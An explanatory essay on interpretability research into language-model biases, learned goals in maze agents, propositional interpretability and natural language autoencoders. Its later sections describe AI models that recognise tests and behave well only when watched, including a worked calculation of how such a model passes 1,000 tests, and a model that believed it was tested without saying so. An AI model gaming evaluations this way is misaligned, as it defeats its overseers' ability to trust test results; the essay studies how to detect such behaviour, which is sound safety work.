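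Correcting a bias does not necessarily reveal its cause. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only translates the argument into logical formulas, and a theorem prover decides whether it is valid. The prover's decision does not depend on how plausible the conclusion is, regardless of why plausibility affects language models.

### Completing an argument instead of judging it

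In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) traced a content effect in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it incomplete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the logit of "C", the correct continuation, with that of "B". The task did not require the model to judge whether an argument was valid.

The circuit Kim and colleagues found corrects a mistake. Some attention heads in early layers push the model towards "B", because the first premise contains "all A are B". Other heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 then suppresses it. Later heads carry "C" to the end of the text, where the model predicts it. Kim and colleagues point out that a human expert would apply a rule of inference instead.

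When they disabled the circuit, the model did worse on arguments with letters, with true premises and with false premises, so the circuit was necessary for all three. They also kept only the circuit and replaced the output of every other attention head with an average. The circuit alone was enough for letters and mostly enough for true premises, but not for false ones, such as "all people are blond". Other heads evidently matter when the premises contradict what the model has learned about the world.

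A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In an argument of this form, the choice between B and C should not depend on what A is. Changing A made no difference on average when the terms were letters, but it reduced the logit difference by 0.66 when they were words. The reduction varied widely between arguments (standard deviation 1.27), so knowledge about particular words probably interferes in some cases and hardly at all in others.

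Kim and colleagues found compatible patterns in Llama 3.2 1B. In two small Qwen models they found a variant in which the suppression happens at the last token. GPT-2 Medium kept nearly the same pattern after further training on argumentative texts, which suggests that the circuit comes from pretraining.

### Does each label name one mechanism?

The transfer tests of Owusu and colleagues suggest a practical criterion: two cases of a bias share a mechanism to the extent that an intervention found in one also works in the other. By this criterion, low and high slot-machine numbers produce the same kind of anchoring within a model. It is less clear whether a base model and its tuned version share a mechanism, because small circuits transfer between them in some conditions but not in others.

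Slot machines and comparison questions may well produce two kinds of anchoring. Susceptibility to each changes differently with model size, and the same instruction to think again reduced only one of them. Psychologists also explain the two separately in people. In the selective-accessibility account, considering whether Norway has 2,500 fjords brings to mind facts that fit such a number, and those facts then influence the estimate. An unrelated number on a slot machine gives people much less to think about. The decisive experiment would be to test the slot-machine circuit on comparison questions in the same model.

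The difference between Qwen and Llama is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms, because two networks could run the same procedure at different depths. To show that the procedures differ, researchers would have to find an intervention that affects the two models differently, such as replacing each model's own guess while leaving the anchor unchanged.

For content effects, the two accounts come from different tasks. A model that judges arguments has to produce a word for validity, and the direction for that word in its activations lies close to the direction for plausibility. A model that completes arguments needs no such word, and its content effects come from attention heads that bring in knowledge about the terms. Both accounts could describe one process, if the heads that carry world knowledge also move the activations along the plausibility direction. Running both tasks on one model,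 and disabling those heads while it judges validity, would show whether they do.

On present evidence, "anchoring" and "content effect" each name a group of related outcomes. Each outcome may have a single mechanism within one model and one type of task. Using the label to predict how a model will behave on a different type of task assumes a similarity that nobody has yet demonstrated.

In both anchoring and content effects, an irrelevant feature of the prompt raises the same logits that relevant evidence raises, and its influence on the answer depends on how strong that evidence is. This would explain why confidence protects against anchoring and why a good chain of thought protects against implausible conclusions. But the softmax function produces this dependence whatever the network computes before it, so the similarity is not evidence of a shared circuit.

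### Two systems or one

Psychologists most often explain human content effects by dual-process theory, in which people accept a plausible conclusion through fast, intuitive thinking but can overrule it by checking the logic slowly and deliberately. Huang and colleagues apply the same idea to anchoring, with people first making a quick judgment near the anchor and then correcting it with effort. Language models seem to show a similar pattern, since they are often more biased when they answer directly than after written reasoning.

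In a language model, however, the same parameters produce both the direct answer and the chain of thought. When it writes a chain of thought, the model runs more times and has more text to work from, but no second system takes over, and the validity and plausibility directions stay aligned. A single system can therefore show the behaviour that psychologists cite as evidence for two systems. This weakens one argument for the two-system theory but does not refute the theory. Its supporters also cite brain-imaging studies that found different regions active in the two kinds of reasoning, and results from language models have no bearing on those studies.

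*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes people, too, as completing patterns with a single network. In this theory, mental effort is just the length of the sequence a person generates before stopping. The theory also covers cases in which thinking longer makes a bias worse. In its main example, someone who strongly believes in gun control reads data that seem to show it doesn't work, and keeps reasoning until they find a supposed flaw.

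Dual-process theory can account for such cases by saying that deliberate thinking sometimes defends an intuition instead of checking it, but then the theory no longer predicts whether deliberation will help. Results from language models are just as mixed, and to predict them it is more useful to ask whether the written steps supply better evidence about the question. The steps usually do for a syllogism, which a model can work through line by line, but may not for the weight of a pelican if the model has nothing to calculate it from.

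## From biases to goals: predicting behaviour in new situations

A developer can measure how strongly a model anchors across a thousand questions and still not know how it will answer a different kind of question. Safety researchers have the same difficulty when they try to find out, before release, whether a model will ever do serious harm. They can test it only in situations that someone has thought of and that are safe to set up, which rules out giving it control of a power grid, for example.

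Researchers therefore need something they can measure in tested situations that predicts behaviour in untested ones. Goals are an obvious candidate, because one goal can influence behaviour in very different situations. Knowing that a colleague badly wants a promotion helps to predict what they will say in meetings and how they will treat a rival. A goal in this sense is a cognitive construct, a quantity that researchers infer from behaviour and keep only if it improves their predictions. As in Dennett's intentional stance, no single part of the system has to correspond to it.

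The alternative is to work out the model's mechanisms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that because researchers don't understand these mechanisms, they can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and struggle to rule it out. But a complete account of a large model's mechanisms may take longer than developers are willing to wait, and describing the model in terms of goals doesn't require one.

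### When training leaves the goal open

Much of the research on learned goals uses small agents in mazes. Researchers train them by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. An agent can learn to move through new mazes competently but head for the wrong thing, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line. During training, going for yellow things earned the same reward as going for lines, so the reward didn't determine which goal the agent should learn. When the test mazes separated colour from shape, the agent reliably went for a yellow gem. The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds, because it would be worrying if one training procedure could produce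 two capable agents with different goals. They also needed a baseline for preferences, since even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects in time.

An agent may have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that sometimes went to a piece of cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been during training. In 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, while a prediction based on three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time. Which goal the network pursued therefore depended partly on the maze, so a researcher who tested it in only one type of maze could have been wrong about its goals.

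### Developmental Cognitive Interpretability

Developmental Cognitive Interpretability is a research programme, proposed in 2026, for predicting an AI system's behaviour in new situations from how its developers trained it. It is cognitive because its explanations use goals, beliefs and preferences, and developmental because it models how these change during training instead of only describing the finished system. It rests on four assumptions, each more specific than the one before:

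1. Behaviour in new situations has some structure and isn't arbitrary.
2. A few variables that people can understand capture this structure.
3. Information about the training is enough to predict how these variables change, without any data from the trained system.
4. Researchers can learn the links from training to variables and from variables to behaviour by studying similar systems, and these links also hold for new kinds of training and new situations.

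The third assumption is the most ambitious. If it is true, a developer could compare several training plans before carrying out any of them.

The evidence so far comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. One agent might learn to reach red crosses, and another might train on red crosses first and then on black rings. For some agents, the training mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward.

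After training, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on as a goal. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs, each in 100 mazes.

### From 276 choices to 24 values

To summarise the choices, Brown and Young gave each object a value *V* for each agent and assumed that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*V*_A − *V*_B))].

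This is the Boltzmann choice rule. The agent usually picks the object with the higher value, and does so more consistently when the difference is larger. Suppose a red cross has a value of 1.8, a blue cross 1.1 and a black ring 0. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| Choice | Difference in value | Probability of the first object |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross or blue cross | 0.7 | 67% |
| Blue cross or black ring | 1.1 | 75% |
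| Red cross or black ring | 1.8 | 86% |

The odds in the first two rows are about 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, so under the rule they must be about 6 to 1 in the last row. If an agent preferred the black ring to the red cross despite the first two rows, no set of values would fit its choices. The rule could have failed in this way here, because training did not reward consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

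Brown and Young fitted the values to three-quarters of each agent's pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were correct. Twenty-four values therefore summarise the 276 comparisons fairly well, which supports the first two assumptions for these agents.

The values also show that the training goal's shape generally had more influence than its colour, and that crosses had the most influence. The agent that preferred the yellow gem showed the opposite pattern, so both preferences are findings about particular networks and mazes.

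### Predicting the values from the training

Fitting values to an agent's choices requires watching the agent. To predict the values from training alone, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It gives each colour and each shape a value and adds the two to get the value of an object. It then simulates training by raising the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a target. In a simplified version, the change in a feature's value is

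(target − current value of the goal) × feature's learning rate / sum of the two features' learning rates.

Suppose the target is 1.5, all values start at zero, and crosses have twice the learning rate of colours. Training on red crosses and then on blue crosses gives:

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Red crosses, then blue crosses | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
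| Blue crosses only | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The agent in the middle row learns little about blue because it already values a blue cross fairly highly for its familiar shape. It now values a red cross at 1.83 and a blue cross at 1.50, so it would choose the red one about 58% of the time, even though it was trained most recently on blue crosses.

Brown and Young found both effects in their agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and agents learned less about a new feature when it appeared with a familiar one. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone later added to the light. The method resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a well-known model of blocking. The full version of Brown and Young's method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.

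The full method has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents. Fitted to the whole dataset, it predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of comparisons. When Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, accuracy was 79.03%. Both figures exclude near-ties. The lower one probably includes more pairs in which the agent rarely reached either object, so its preference was calculated from few episodes.

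Neither percentage tests the fourth assumption, since the method had already seen the agents it was predicting. The table shows errors that do test it, alongside the fit to the whole dataset. The measure is the gap between predicted and observed probabilities, which is 0 for perfect predictions:

| Method | Whole dataset | Unseen training histories | Two-stage training, after fitting to one-stage only |
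|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The method did almost as well on unseen training histories as on those used to fit it, and it extended reasonably well from one stage of training to two. Values fitted directly to each agent's choices would have an error of 0.092 on the whole dataset, so predicting from the training history alone achieves almost four-fifths of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. But ignoring the order of the stages barely increased the error. For most of these agents, what they trained on mattered much more than the order they trained on it, which makes the experiment weaker evidence for a specifically developmental account.

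Nobody has yet tested the method on language models. The maze experiment used one type of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Researchers have found that language models' stated preferences often fit rules like Boltzmann's, which is some reason for optimism. But Brown and Young knew in advance that colour and shape were the features that mattered, and nobody has a list of the features that matter in the situations a language model encounters. They could also find out how training affects values by training hundreds of agents, which no developer can afford to do with its largest models. The proposed next step is to train language models towards certain character traits and predict how they rank values when forced to choose.

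### Same behaviour, different goals

An agent trained only to reach red crosses in mazes might be pursuing red things, crosses or anything that isn't a wall. All three goals produce the same behaviour in training. Similarly, several processes can produce the same bias. Researchers can often solve both problems by finding a case where the explanations predict different behaviour. A maze with a red ring and a blue cross would be enough to distinguish an agent that pursues red things from one that pursues crosses.

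That solution assumes the system behaves in the test as it would anywhere else. A language model might behave well because it has acceptable goals, or because it has recognised the test and behaving well there helps it reach some other goal later. The two explanations predict different behaviour only in situations the model believes are real.

A model that misbehaves in 1% of situations, whether or not it is being tested, has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 independent tests. Now suppose another model recognises 990 of the 1,000 tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real. It can fail only the other ten tests, so it has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000. Another thousand tests that it recognises would provide no further evidence.

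Choosing the wrong explanation also has worse consequences for a goal than it usually does for a bias. If researchers misidentify the process behind anchoring, their correction may not work, but they can see that the estimates are still off. If they misidentify the goal of a model that behaves well only in tests, all their results will look fine, and the model will fail after release.

Two goals may fit the same behaviour even though the training makes one of them much more likely. Developmental Cognitive Interpretability therefore tries to tell them apart using evidence from training as well as from the finished model. Reward alone can't show which goal is more likely, because a model earns the same reward whether it behaves well for the right reason or the wrong one. Researchers would have to learn from similar systems which goal such training tends to produce. They could do this in the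 mazes because the agents' choices revealed their preferences. For hidden goals, they would need a collection of models whose real goals were already known by other means.

### Beliefs and desires instead of features

A system's goals may still not be enough to explain its behaviour. The network that went to the top-right corner might have had the goal of reaching the corner, or it might have had the goal of reaching the cheese and a belief that the cheese was there. Predicting its next move requires knowing its beliefs as well as its goals.

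Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability should aim to identify a system's propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and a propositional attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a 50% probability. His ideal is a "thought log" that records all the system's relevant attitudes over time.

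A probe or a steering vector usually identifies a feature or a concept. Chalmers argues that this leaves out which proposition the model represents and what attitude it has towards that proposition, such as whether it is a belief or a goal. If researchers find that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a model that assesses loans might believe that banks often turn down members of a certain group, or it might have the goal of turning them down. The proposition is nearly the same in both cases, but only the model with the goal is trying to discriminate.

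A propositional account requires much more of researchers than describing a bias does. To establish that Qwen3-8B anchors, Jhang needed estimates, two irrelevant numbers and a standard for what counts as an error. The result would be the same whether the model believed the number, supposed it for the sake of argument or represented only its digits. For a propositional account, researchers would have to determine which of these is true. They would also have to identify the model's beliefs and goals together, because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. The values in Brown and Young's experiment correspond to only part of such an account, because they describe an agent's preferences on the assumption that it can tell the objects apart.

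One objection is that language models may have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that researchers can use broader notions that don't require a mind. In this broader sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it wants anything. He also accepts the long-standing complaint of the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms, and that researchers may have to replace them with more precise ones. Bias labels may also need to be replaced with more precise terms.

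Philosophers in the 1970s disagreed about what evidence an interpreter may use to work out a person's beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson allowed only the person's behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about them. Bigelow and colleagues' original version of cognitive interpretability is closer to Davidson's view, whereas Chalmers concentrates on internal mechanisms. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, researchers have a practical reason to side with Lewis and examine its internal mechanisms as well.

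### Putting internal activity into words

The main project of Anthropic's interpretability team had been a complete mechanistic account of neural networks. In December 2026, the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models' cognition at several levels of abstraction. Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

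One of Lindsey's reasons is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that investigations of misconduct, such as models' attacks on real computer systems, often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Even a complete list of connections wouldn't show this directly.

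Natural language autoencoders describe a language model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy receives a vector of internal activity and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

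Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped researchers find cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. That finding has the form Chalmers asks for, an attitude (belief) towards a proposition (that this is a test). Researchers could also use such findings to identify which test results to distrust when a model behaves well only when tested.

However, the training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The second copy might rebuild the vector equally well from "the model believes this is a test" and "this text resembles a test", although only the first attributes a belief to the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main cases with other methods, including changes to the prompt. If the model believes it is being tested, removing the signs of a test should change the description, and also the behaviour if the belief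 affects it. Lindsey describes improving and evaluating tools that inspect internal activity as increasingly urgent.

The change of direction is partly encouraging for cognitive interpretability. Lindsey also leads Anthropic's "Model Psych" team, which studies the internal basis of phenomena such as introspection, personas and awareness of being evaluated, according to a profile by MATS, a research training programme. These concepts describe models at a level between test scores and circuits. But if written reasoning reveals less and less, methods that use only inputs and outputs will have less evidence to draw on. The change therefore favours cognitive descriptions that researchers can check against internal activity over the purely behavioural approach that was first called cognitive interpretability.

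Reading a model's current activity also cannot replace a theory of its goals. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from inactive ones. A neural network would encode active attitudes in its activations and inactive ones in its weights, so a tool that puts activations into words can report only the active ones. A model that would misuse control of a power grid may have no active thought about power grids while helping someone with a recipe. To predict what it would do, researchers would still need something like the values in the maze experiment, which apply to choices the agent has never faced.
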